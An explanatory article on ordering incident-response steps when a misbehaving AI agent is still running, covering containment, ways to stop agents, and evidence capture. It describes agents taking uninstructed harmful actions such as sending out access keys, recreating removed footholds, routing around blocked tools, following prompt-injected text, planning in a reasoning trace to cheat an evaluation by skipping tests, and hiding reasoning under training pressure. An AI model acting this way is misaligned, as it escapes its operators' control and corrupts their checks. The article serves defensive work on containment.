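# Why the order of remediation steps matters when a misbehaving AI agent is still running

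## Incident response and what a running agent changes

Incident response is the work an organisation does after something goes wrong with its computer security, to find out what happened, stop it, clean up and get back to normal. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools it can use to act toward a goal, such as fixing a bug or answering mail. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and attackers sometimes take control of them, so response teams now handle incidents that involve agents. Most of the steps are old ones, and the harder part is choosing their order, because the agent, or malicious software around it, may keep acting while the responders work.

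### Containment, eradication and recovery

Suppose an intruder gets the password to an accountant's work laptop. They log in remotely, install a program that records every keystroke, and create a second account so they can get back in later. Some days later, the IT department notices logins at three in the morning.

Containment means keeping an incident from spreading or doing further harm. Here, IT takes the laptop off the network and locks the accountant's account. The intruder can no longer use the laptop to reach the payroll server, although the keystroke recorder is still on the disk and the second account still exists. This gives IT time to plan the remaining steps, which is partly why the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2012, recommends early containment.

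Eradication means removing the cause of the incident and anything left behind that could restart it. IT deletes the recorder and the second account, finds out how the password leaked, prevents it from leaking that way again, and checks other machines for the same traces. The second account is a foothold, the usual term for anything in a system that lets an intruder regain access.

During recovery, responders return the systems to normal use and check that they are sound. IT rebuilds the laptop from a clean copy, the accountant chooses a new password, and someone watches the login records more closely for a while, because attackers often return to a target after succeeding once. Responders call this whole process remediation.

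If the accountant instead changes the password on the laptop as soon as they hear about the night-time logins, while the laptop is still online and before anyone has found the recorder, the intruder reads the new password as it is typed. Everybody else thinks the problem is solved. The password change was necessary, but it came too early. Real intruders often watch the response and try to collect new passwords as staff change them, according to *Cyber Attacks and Remediation*, a guide from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency.

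### Where the phases come from

The 2012 manual, NIST SP 800-61 Revision 2, was the standard American account of incident response for over a decade. It described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review whose lessons feed the next round of preparation. The third phase contained the three steps that matter most here. NIST put eradication after containment, but noted that some incidents need no eradication and that in others it happens during recovery. It listed disabling breached accounts under eradication and changing passwords under recovery, so work on credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let someone into a system) came after containment, which is the right order for the laptop.

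In April 2025 NIST replaced the manual with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Revision 3 explains that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take months. Revision 3 therefore replaces the separate cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Containment and eradication fall under Respond, while recovery is its own function.

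Revision 3 also gives much less practical detail, on the grounds that such detail changes too fast for one fixed document. On sequence, it advises only eradicating after containing, beginning recovery during or after the response, and checking restored systems for signs of compromise before returning them to normal use. For the rest, Nelson and colleagues point organisations toward their own procedures, often in the form of playbooks, which are written instructions for who does what, in what order, in a given kind of incident. The superseded text and the French guide explain more about why one step should precede another.

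ANSSI published that guide in English in the same month as Revision 3. It splits the work differently:

- Containment slows the attacker down and gives the defenders time and a clearer view.
- Eviction removes the attacker from a small trusted core, meaning the systems from which administrators control everything else.
- Eradication uses that core as a base for cleaning the rest of the network.
- Rebuilding runs alongside all of this and restores what the attack damaged.

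In NIST's terms, eviction is the first and most delicate part of eradication. ANSSI makes it a separate step because using machines the attacker still controls to clean a network tends to fail. It recommends preparing for days or weeks, then switching abruptly to the new core, within hours if possible, to give the attacker little chance to adapt. Eradication afterwards can take months. If eviction fails, the team has to start again from containment. ANSSI also warns that too much haste at any step usually compromises the next.

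These warnings rest on the agency's experience of helping victims, and the guide gives no figures for how often a rushed step backfires. In one case that shows the pattern, an organisation cleaned up incompletely after an intrusion but improved its monitoring in the process (ANSSI, 2024). That monitoring let it notice immediately when the attacker came back, but it had to carry out a second remediation, with the agency's help, to get the attacker out. The attacker's third attempt did not get far because of the changes made by then.

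ANSSI wrote its guide with a remote human attacker in mind, one who notices what the defenders do and responds. It notes that most attacks are not carried out by autonomous code. An AI agent is closer to autonomous code, but it can also read an error message and try something else.

### The parts of an agent

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. The guidance defines an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

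The scaffold carries out most of the steps that a responder needs to understand. It sends the model the goal, the instructions and a record of events so far, all as text. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or something interrupts the loop. Between calls, the model does nothing in that session.

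A chat window is only a view onto this loop, and closing it may or may not stop anything.

| Part | What it does | After the user closes the window |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the next message or tool request | Acts in this session only if the scaffold calls it again |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop and stores its state | Usually stops if it ran inside the closed program; carries on if it runs on a server |
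| Tools | Act on files, websites, mail and other systems | Commands already under way, or jobs set for later, can continue without the model |
| Credentials | Let the tools into other systems | Stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Memory | Holds notes and files for later sessions | Stays in storage, where a later session can read it |
| Sub-agents | Work on parts of the task in loops of their own | Can carry on if their loops run separately |

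Habits from ordinary incidents mislead people most when they deal with credentials. Suppose the accountant had connected an agent to the company mailbox. Locking the accountant's account may not stop the agent, which may hold its own key or a standing grant of access that the accountant approved months ago. Nakash (2026), in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, points out that a password reset often leaves such access untouched, and that disabling the person who installed the agent does not reliably stop it. Someone has to revoke (invalidate) the agent's own credential. Nakash co-founded Reco, which sells software for keeping track of agents, and so has an interest in the problem sounding large, but this point is a fact about how these logins work.

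If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer may have no machine to isolate and no disk to copy. The only evidence may be logs that belong to other companies, which may delete them before the investigation ends.

### Three situations that look alike

An alert shows that a coding agent has sent company access keys to an outside server. At least three quite different things may have happened.

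The agent may have moved the keys uninstructed, perhaps because that was a convenient way to finish its task. NIST, NSA and CISA call a serious case of this a control incident, in which the agent takes significant actions that break the operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. The agent itself is still running, along with any sub-agents and any jobs it has started. Nobody outside wants the keys, but an agent with a task to finish can treat a responder's block as one more obstacle. The three agencies advise companies to build their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points. OpenAI's agents in June and July 2026 are the main example.

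The agent may instead have followed text that an attacker planted. Agents read web pages, documents and calendar invitations, and a model can mistake a sentence in one of them for an order from its user, a trick known as prompt injection. The same loop is running with the same credentials, but here there is an adversary, who may be waiting for the keys or may have lost interest weeks ago. Stopping the agent ends the session but leaves the text in place for the next agent that opens the document. The October guidance counts such actions as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, so it does not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

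In the remaining case, the model did nothing wrong. Malware got into the agent's tooling, for instance through a software package the agent installed or through a hook, a setting that runs a command automatically at an event such as the start of a session. The malware is an ordinary program that can use any credentials it finds on the machine, and stopping the model does not stop it. The adversary is the malware's author, who need not be watching because they can program its reactions to the defenders' moves in advance. Mini Shai-Hulud, malware from May 2026, was programmed to retaliate if responders revoked tokens too early.

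Official categories do not quite match these distinctions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Prompt injection and compromised software packages both fall under attacks. That grouping makes sense for deciding which office should write the guidance, but a responder deciding what to switch off needs to tell the two apart.

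Responders will often have to choose their first step without knowing which situation they are in, because the records rarely make it clear in the first hour. As Nakash notes, a user's real instruction, an injected one and a stranger using a stolen token can all look like authorised activity in an application's logs, so responders tend to find out late who was behind an action. The situations also overlap. Mario Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software package supply chain, yet his list starts with OpenAI's case from July, in which the agents themselves were the problem.

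Incidents in which outside attackers use agents are different, because the agent belongs to the attacker and the victim generally cannot stop its loop or inspect its scaffold. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many such incidents in the United States, and finds that the agents make intrusions faster and more numerous without changing the techniques.

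### The question of order

One remediation step can destroy what another step needs, or trigger the harm it was meant to prevent. Cleaning a machine destroys the traces that would have shown what else needed cleaning. Disconnecting a machine can be worse. NIST described a malicious process that regularly contacts another computer and overwrites or encrypts the whole disk if the contact fails because a responder has pulled the cable. Partly for such reasons, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), in joint advice with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, told responders to collect evidence first and then act without alerting the intruder. But waiting is also risky, because whatever is still running can reach more systems, and NIST warned that an organisation that knowingly lets this happen may be liable for the damage. Responders therefore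 have to work out which steps can safely come first while the agent, or the malware beside it, can still act.

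## Stopping the agent before cleaning up after it

Responders should normally stop a misbehaving agent before removing anything it left behind, because a running agent can restore what they remove. The agent need not be hostile to do this. If its task is to produce a nightly report and responders delete the job that produces it, the agent will probably treat the missing job as a fault and recreate it.

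### Why cleaning has to wait

Suppose an agent has left 40 footholds on a company's servers: scheduled jobs, spare access keys, and hooks that run at startup. The responders can remove 20 an hour. If they stop the agent first, they finish in two hours.

Suppose an agent has 40 footholds and responders can remove 20 an hour. If they leave the agent running and it adds 15 an hour, the total falls by only five an hour, so the cleanup takes eight hours and they have to remove 160 footholds instead of 40. If it adds 20 an hour, the total never falls.

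If an agent starts with *F* footholds and adds *a* more per hour while responders remove *r* per hour, the clean-up takes *F* / (*r* − *a*) hours, provided *r* is larger than *a*. The time rises steeply as *a* approaches *r*.

| Footholds the agent adds per hour | Hours until none are left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 19 | 40 |
| 20 or more | Never |

A team that works slightly faster than the agent is in nearly as bad a position as one that works slightly slower. The team usually won't know whether it is faster, because it doesn't start with a list of the agent's footholds.

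Real incidents are less smooth than this, since an agent may create most of its footholds in one burst and then none for hours. The formula also treats the last foothold like all the others, which is too optimistic, because one working access key may be enough for a running agent to log back in and rebuild the rest. If responders have a 98% chance of finding each foothold, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 40 is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise*, a guide for organisations whose login systems an attacker has taken over, warns that any foothold the investigation misses can give the attacker continued access.

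A foothold that responders miss is still a risk after the agent has stopped, particularly if it is a scheduled job that would restart the agent. But the agent can't add more footholds while it is stopped, so responders can search again the next day for any that remain.

A running agent may also be able to read the remediation plan. If it has access to the company's chat and ticket system, it can find a message about which keys the team will delete at noon. Australia's *Information security manual*, in its *Guidelines for cyber security incidents* (2026), tells organisations to plan remediation on trusted systems separate from the compromised one. This advice was written with human intruders in mind, but it is also relevant to agents, which read messages faster.

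Where malware in the agent's tooling made the footholds, the malware is what responders have to stop first.

### Ways to stop an agent

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to build ways in advance to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" agents. Those verbs cover quite different actions. Suppose the accountant's agent now handles supplier invoices. It reads the mailbox, updates the ledger and prepares payments. Its scaffold runs on a rented server and calls a vendor-hosted model. Two sub-agents check invoices, and a scheduled job wakes the main agent at six each morning. Someone notices that the agent has been forwarding invoices to an unknown address.

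The company could do any of the following, from the narrowest stop to the widest.

| Stop | What survives it | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Block single tools, such as sending mail | The loop, all other tools, and commands already under way | Try a harmless use of the blocked tool with the agent's own access, and see it fail |
| Pause the loop, so that the scaffold stops calling the model | Commands already under way, sub-agents with loops of their own, and the agent's plan | The vendor's usage log shows no new calls from that session |
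| Cut the server's network connection | Programs on the server, and anything that runs elsewhere | Test connections in both directions, and look for traffic in the network's own logs |
| End the run by shutting down the scaffold | Files, memory, scheduled jobs, and any service that restarts the scaffold | The process is gone, and is still gone some minutes later |
| Stop sub-agents and schedulers too | Hooks, and jobs the agent set up on systems nobody has checked | Compare what is running with the record of what the agent started, then wait past the next scheduled time |
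| Withdraw the model, so that nobody can call it | Ordinary scripts, copies of the model, and scaffolds that can switch to another model | Calls fail with every key, and usage falls to zero |

Blocking a tool lets the rest of the agent's work continue, but an agent that is refused the tool may try to do the same thing another way. If it can run commands on the server, for example, it can probably send mail without the mail tool. The block also has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as a gateway that all its traffic passes through.

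Pausing the agent is less disruptive than the wider stops, and it keeps evidence that ending the run may destroy. But when somebody resumes the loop, the scaffold sends the model the same record and plan as before the pause, so the agent can continue what it was doing.

The effect of cutting the network depends on where the agent's parts run. If the company disconnects the rented server, the scaffold can no longer reach the vendor's model, so the loop stalls. If it disconnects the accountant's office, the agent is unaffected. An agent whose model runs on the same machine as its scaffold can keep changing local files while offline. Messages it could not send may go out as soon as the connection returns.

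Ending the run may not stop the agent, because server software commonly restarts crashed programs and may not distinguish a crash from a responder's shutdown. The scaffold can be running again within seconds. Similarly, a coordinating agent that loses a sub-agent may start another. Responders should therefore first stop the restart service, the scheduler and the coordinating agent, since each can start other processes. They can then end the sub-agents, which may otherwise keep running on their own. In the invoice example, responders should not be confident that the agent has stopped until six the next morning has passed without it starting again.

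Withdrawing the model is the broadest way to stop an agent, and generally only the company that hosts the model can do it for everyone. A customer can cut off only its own access. A full withdrawal also interrupts every unrelated use of the model, so a vendor is unlikely to do it over one customer's invoices. A developer whose own agents are misbehaving across many machines has more reason to do it, but withdrawal still does not stop a copy that has already left the developer's systems. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could run a model without monitoring or copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

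Credentials survive all six stops, so containment is incomplete until someone also deals with any access key that the agent has passed on.

Where possible, the checks in the table rely on records outside the agent's control. A dashboard that shows the agent as stopped may only repeat what the scaffold last recorded about itself. Records from the mail server, the ledger and the bank are better evidence because they show what actually arrived. In its November alert about attackers' agents, CISA advises organisations to copy their logs to a separate platform and protect them from tampering, which is just as useful when the agent is their own. A log that shows no activity is weak evidence if the agent had nothing to do in that hour, so an active test, such as trying the blocked tool, is worth running.

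### Contain at once, or watch and evict

Many experienced responders advise against stopping a human intruder quickly. They prefer to watch in secret until they know which machines, accounts and footholds are involved, and then cut off all of the intruder's access at once.

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), published by CISA and partner agencies from four other countries, lists several quick reactions as mistakes. If defenders block the servers that an intruder uses, the intruder can easily set up new ones, and the defenders can no longer see what the intruder is doing. If defenders reset only the few passwords they know are compromised, the intruder probably has others or can create them. The agencies compare this to whack-a-mole. An intruder who notices the response may also hide their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware.

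*Clear and Hold*, an article by a remediation lead at the security company Symantec, identifies the most common mistake as starting before preparation is complete. The author prefers "shock and awe", in which a single unexpected operation removes the intruder's connections, credentials and tools, often at an hour when the intruder is usually inactive. Secrecy matters for this approach, and Microsoft likewise puts secure communications before any other step so that the response takes the attacker by surprise.

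An intruder can steal more each day that responders spend watching, and responders cannot always wait until they understand everything. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, teams often design containment before they know the full scope of a compromise, so their plans tend to be overly cautious.

Australia's *Information security manual* gives different advice for malicious code and intrusions. Organisations should isolate systems infected with malicious code as a priority, because the infection can spread. They may let an intrusion continue for a short period "in limited circumstances", to learn its extent or plan the response, but they have to take legal advice and consult the system's owners first.

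The manual's guidance on coordinated remediation has also changed. An earlier version of one control, reproduced on myctrl.tools' *ISM-1732* page, called for all remediation to happen during the same planned outage, as far as possible. Since September 2026 the control has called for organisations to coordinate and sequence the work to limit the chances of a new compromise, while allowing for business needs. The new wording still permits a single outage, but it also permits a quick containment followed by a longer clean-up.

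The response to the SolarWinds intrusion is a good example of the patient approach. Attackers put malicious code into several versions of Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product, and used it to enter the networks of US government agencies and others, then moved from there into Microsoft cloud systems. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) was for agencies that had used the affected software and found signs of further activity by the attackers.

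CISA divided the work into three phases. Before eviction, an agency had to work out which systems trusted one another, investigate suspicious accounts, look for the attackers' traces and reduce the number of connections to the internet. It had to discuss all this away from the compromised network. The eviction itself then followed a fixed order:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset, twice, the account that Windows uses to sign login tickets.
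3. Remove the malware found earlier, while the resets spread through the network.
4. Check the software on network devices, and reload it where possible.
5. Remove suspicious second-factor login tokens.
6. Rebuild compromised machines.
7. Regain control of the administrator accounts.
8. Change passwords and other secrets throughout the network.
9. Separate the cloud accounts from the office network and clean them.
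10. Clear stored internet address records and restart the machines.
11. Verify that every step is complete.

The third phase began with a report to senior leaders, who had to decide whether they trusted the work enough to reconnect. CISA expected agencies to be offline for three to five days.

Technical details determine some of the order. The signing account needs two resets because Windows stores the account's previous password as well as its current one. Agencies have to finish the resets before restarting the network devices, because a restart could interrupt them. CISA does not explain the position of every step, but it insists that agencies follow the sequence.

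This plan allowed for a slow response. Agencies had until 16 July 2021 to finish, or 90 days from the discovery of further activity. But once the eviction started, cutting off the intruder was the first step and removing malware was the third. The two camps therefore agree on the most important point about order, which is to stop the intruder before cleaning up, and disagree about how long to watch the intruder first.

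CISA also allowed an agency to take only its compromised systems offline and leave the rest connected, if it could authoritatively identify every compromised system. Identifying them all is hard because an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user.

### What machine speed changes

The case for waiting depends on defenders learning enough from a day of watching to outweigh the harm done in that time. This is much less plausible with a fast agent. In the illustration above, an agent adding 15 footholds an hour would go from 40 to 160 during an eight-hour day of watching, and cleaning up after the stop would then take eight hours instead of two. In a separate post about AI incidents, Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety filter can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

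Watching the agent is also less necessary when it is the company's own, because the scaffold normally records its tool requests and the company can study them after stopping it. Investigators of a human intruder lack this advantage, since the intruder's plans are in their head. This approach depends on the record being complete. If a sub-agent ran somewhere without logs, stopping it may end the only chance to see what it was doing.

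Surprise also matters less, at least if the stop is complete. A human who is tipped off has time to react, but an agent cannot react once its loop and those of its sub-agents have halted. There is also little reason to wait for the agent to go to sleep, although one that runs on a schedule will have gaps between runs. After a partial stop, however, an agent that finds one tool blocked can try another, and if responders stop a group of agents one at a time, the remaining ones may notice the errors and change course. The old warning about whack-a-mole is therefore still a reason to stop all the agents together.

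The risk of provoking damage is the strongest reason for delay, because malware like Mini Shai-Hulud can cause damage automatically in response to what defenders do. Responders who suspect a built-in trigger have good reason to look for it before they cut anything off. They may also be able to suspend the malicious program instead of disconnecting it. This prevents the program from running its own trigger, although a second program may be monitoring it.

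Preparation still matters, but much of it can happen before the incident. CISA now tells organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". For developers of advanced agents, NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, enforced automatically by software. Whoever notices the invoice agent misbehaving at three in the morning should already have permission to pause it. If they first have to find a lawyer and the owner of the accounting system, the agent will keep running for the rest of the night.

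There is little case left, then, for letting a company's own agent run on real systems while people watch. An outside attacker's agents are harder to deal with because the victim cannot simply halt them. The victim still has to investigate to find the footholds, and a clumsy block still gives the attacker information. But the victim now has less time, so it seems sensible to isolate the clearly compromised machines at once and prepare the wider eviction while that isolation holds. This is a judgement, since none of these agencies gives figures comparing early containment with a later, coordinated eviction, for human intruders or for agents.

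### When a sudden stop does damage

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause another incident. Suppose the invoice agent has sent a payment to the bank but has not yet entered it in the ledger. If the company ends the run then, the ledger shows an unpaid invoice, and somebody may pay it again. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases may leave half of them in each. Stopping an agent that controls physical equipment can be dangerous. If the agent has opened the valve that fills a tank and was going to close it in ten minutes, a person or another system now has to close it.

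Cutting the network can also affect systems that nobody thought of. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that Australian authorities have told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to isolate systems for three months. This is difficult because systems that seem separate often share routers, storage, login services and time sources. A nationwide outage at the telecoms company Telstra on 8 July 2026 interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria.

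These drawbacks give responders a reason to keep a stop as narrow as they safely can, but if they can't tell what the agent has touched, they may suspend far more than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that ordinary incident-response frameworks do not deal adequately with uncontrollable behaviour by AI systems.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for a gradual approach. It describes monitoring and control software built around an agent. Most of the paper's authors worked on model risk at the bank Barclays, and their main example is a trading agent. Such an agent may buy an asset and then make a second trade to protect the bank if the price falls. If someone terminates the agent between the two trades, the bank is exposed to that fall. Stopping an agent that oversees risk could also leave a whole trading desk without supervision.

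They propose four levels of containment:

1. The agent keeps working, with closer monitoring and human approval for high-risk decisions.
2. It may finish its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. It loses access to some kinds of tools, or keeps them in a read-only form.
4. It moves to an isolated environment, where its tool requests get realistic replies but have no effect on anything outside.

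Termination is a last resort for critical violations that these levels fail to control. The restrictions can extend to sub-agents, so that the main agent cannot use a blocked tool through a sub-agent.

The appropriate level of containment depends partly on how capable the agent is. Wang and colleagues score an agent from 0 to 3 on twelve abilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (which includes how much it remembers between sessions). They add up the scores and divide by the maximum of 36. An agent with 30 points gets 0.83, which puts it in the highest of four tiers because that tier starts above 0.75. An agent in a higher tier faces stricter containment for the same violation.

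The fourth level would address the old dispute by letting responders keep watching an agent after it can no longer do harm, which they can rarely do with a human intruder. It works only if the simulated replies are convincing and the isolation holds.

But there is little evidence of how well MI9 would work in an emergency. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model. It detected 99.81% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts while they were happening, compared with about 12% and 2% for the two alternatives tested. The test also did not compare gradual containment with a sudden stop, so it doesn't show which would have left less damage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs trials in live production and against deliberate attacks.

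A more basic problem with relying on MI9 here is that it assumes someone can pause or contain the agent, which may be in doubt during an incident. It also excludes compromised software in the supply chain, so it does not cover malware in the agent's tooling. Its first two levels leave the agent acting on real systems. Letting an agent finish its current task is reasonable if the task is a trade, but not if it is copying access keys to an outside server, because that task is itself the harm.

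The damage from a sudden stop is a good reason to prepare for one. The company can set up its databases to undo a half-finished change. A bank can have a trader or a simple program ready to complete the protective trade. Engineers already build valves that close by themselves when the control signal disappears, and a tank controlled by an agent should have one. These measures reduce the damage from a sudden stop without requiring the agent to keep running.

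Without such preparations, a gradual stop may be better if the violation is minor and the agent's current task is dangerous to interrupt. The clean-up still has to wait until the agent can no longer change the systems that the responders will clean. MI9's third level can achieve this if it removes every tool that can write to those systems, and the fourth achieves it if the isolation holds. With the invoice agent, the company could pause the loop and the sub-agents, disable the six o'clock job, and have the accountant check with the bank which payments had gone through. The accountant could then correct the ledger by hand before anyone deleted what the agent had left.

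## Capturing evidence before it is lost

Whatever the invoice agent left on the company's systems is also evidence of what it did, so responders need to copy it before they remove it. Some evidence disappears even earlier, when they stop the agent.

### The order of volatility

Investigators try to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, and they call the resulting list the order of volatility. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, gave the best-known version, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 3227. For a typical computer, the order is:

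1. The processor's registers and cache
2. Memory, the list of running programs, and the state of network connections
3. Temporary files
4. The disk
5. Logs about the machine that other systems hold
6. The physical set-up and the layout of the network
7. Archives, such as backup tapes

Memory is lost when the machine loses power, but the disk will usually still be readable next week. An investigator who spends two hours copying the disk first may find that the memory has changed.

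Brezinski and Killalea warn against shutting a machine down before all the evidence has been copied, partly because an intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy it. They also warn of "deadman switches", like the one NIST described, that wipe evidence when the machine loses its network connection. But they put one protective step before the copying, which is to close off the ways outsiders could still change the system. So even the traditional procedure includes some containment before capture, as long as the machine stays on.

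### Rebuilding the list for an agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a nine-level order of volatility for AI systems, which ranks evidence from most to least easily lost. The first level is the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. They consider recovering its contents largely aspirational with current tools. The second is the context, all the text the model received before it wrote a particular reply. The last two are the model's weights and its training data.

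They also find that the shortest-lived evidence often survives only if somebody arranged in advance to record it, while the longest-lived is usually held by the model's developer, where the victim cannot get it. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold, since nobody has tried it across a body of real investigations.

A company that runs an agent on somebody else's model needs a list of the evidence it can copy. The table is in rough order of urgency, although a short retention setting can make any item the most urgent.

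| Evidence | Steps that destroy it | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Live context and process memory | Ending the process; restarting the machine | The current context as text, then a copy of memory |
| Messages between agents | Ending the agents, if the messages exist only in memory; deleting the account or channel that holds them | The whole exchange, with times and senders |
| Temporary files | Restarting or reimaging (wiping and reinstalling) the machine; letting a hosted workspace expire | The temporary folders |
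| Tool-call logs | Reimaging the machine; automatic clean-up | Each request, its result and its time |
| Reasoning traces | Deleting the session or account; reimaging, if the traces are local | The trace as the provider supplied it |
| Memory stores | Clearing the agent's memory; letting another session change it | A dated copy |
| Retrieved documents | Deleting or correcting a document that misled the agent | The text the agent received, and its source |
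| Model version and settings | Updating the model or the scaffold | The version, standing instructions, settings and list of tools |
| Provider-side logs | Deleting the account; shortening the retention period; waiting too long | A written request to the provider to preserve them |

Responders can avoid several of these losses. They can disable an account instead of deleting it, which cuts off access but leaves the mailbox and messages in place. They can also move a poisoned document to a folder that no agent can read. Copying a memory store takes little time, and responders can clear it afterwards.

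Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They installed it on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), gave it a series of tasks, and copied the disk after each one. They then compared successive copies to see which files each task had changed.

The disk held full transcripts of conversations and tool calls. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it. But OpenClaw never stores the context exactly as the model received it, and entries in its register of sub-agents may last only an hour by default.

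Its event logs are even easier to destroy by accident. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts or when someone changes the logging settings. A responder who restarts the agent two days after an incident, or turns on more detailed logging to investigate, can therefore erase the logs from the day of the incident.

If the model runs on the company's own machine, process memory can contain more than responders expect. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put unique markers into prompts and searched the memory of the program serving the model. Each answer left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in memory. After twelve users had taken turns, a single snapshot still contained prompts from eleven of them.

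Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as a privacy flaw, but it may help an investigator. A copy of live memory may be the only way to recover a prompt that nobody logged, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), and that copy can't be made after the process ends. The copy will also contain other people's prompts, so the company should restrict who can open it.

If a vendor hosts the model, the customer may still be able to copy the scaffold's memory, which can contain the context.

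### Records that expire at the provider

Records held by a provider can expire while responders work, and the time limits vary a lot. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps most of its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Files in a workspace that OpenAI hosts disappear when the workspace expires. Some responses that an agent requests in the background last only about ten minutes, unless the customer has asked OpenAI to store them.

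Anthropic does not keep prompts and outputs from its API by default, according to its *API and data retention*, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. It keeps transcripts from agents it hosts until the customer deletes them.

Suppose a company discovers that an attacker has been feeding instructions to its agent for three weeks. If the provider keeps records for 30 days, the company has nine days before the earliest records of the attack expire. A customer with a zero-retention agreement may have no provider copy to request, so it has to keep its own records.

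Shortening the retention period after a leak, even to protect privacy, can destroy evidence. Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* warns that as soon as an administrator saves the change, the service schedules everything older than the new limit for permanent deletion.

Even when the provider has a log, the customer may not be able to get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence, so investigators often depend on voluntary cooperation. They recommend asking early, and it makes sense to send the request in the first hours, while others are still working on the machines.

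### Why running the agent again is not enough

A missing record matters because the company may not be able to recreate it by giving the agent the same task again. Repeating the task often works with ordinary software, but an agent may act differently on the second run.

When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of tasks that it checks periodically, even though they had held fixed everything they could. During clean-up, a responder who reran the request and found a scheduled job might delete the matching job on the real system and never look at the file.

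They give three reasons for the variation. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different tool requests. The context also changes from run to run because the scaffold adds new notes and files. And outside services return different answers at different times. If an agent deleted customer records, the records it originally saw may no longer exist.

Small chances of a different decision add up over a long task. If each of 50 decisions has a 95% chance of coming out the same way in a rerun, independently of the others, the chance of repeating the whole sequence is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%.

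Failing to reproduce the behaviour is also weak evidence that a planted instruction didn't cause it. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Playbook Breaks* that the same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. If an instruction works one time in ten, there is about a 12% chance that 20 reruns will all fail to reproduce the behaviour. A rerun that does reproduce it shows that the instruction can cause the behaviour, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original incident.

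The provider may also update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation, and an outside investigator usually can't verify that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a particular action to an exact model, configuration and set of retrieved data. No standard tool for this exists yet, but a developer can at least keep the old model. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that after the July 2026 incident, OpenAI deactivated the model involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

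Reruns are still useful for testing explanations, as long as the tools are simulated and cannot repeat the damage. They can also show where a program keeps its files, since OpenClaw's configuration files and folder layout stayed the same across runs. To make reruns more informative, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends saving the model version, the random seeds, the settings that control randomness, and the state of each tool before, during and after each use.

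### What a reasoning trace can prove

Many models write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they act. The trace seems like the obvious place to find out why an agent did something, and it is sometimes very revealing. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

But a trace is also text the model generated, and the model's computation may have depended on something else. Gruber and Hilgert cite two 2025 papers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, and conclude that models frequently leave out the cues that shaped their answers. Training can make this worse, because penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, according to earlier research that Ezell and colleagues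 discuss.

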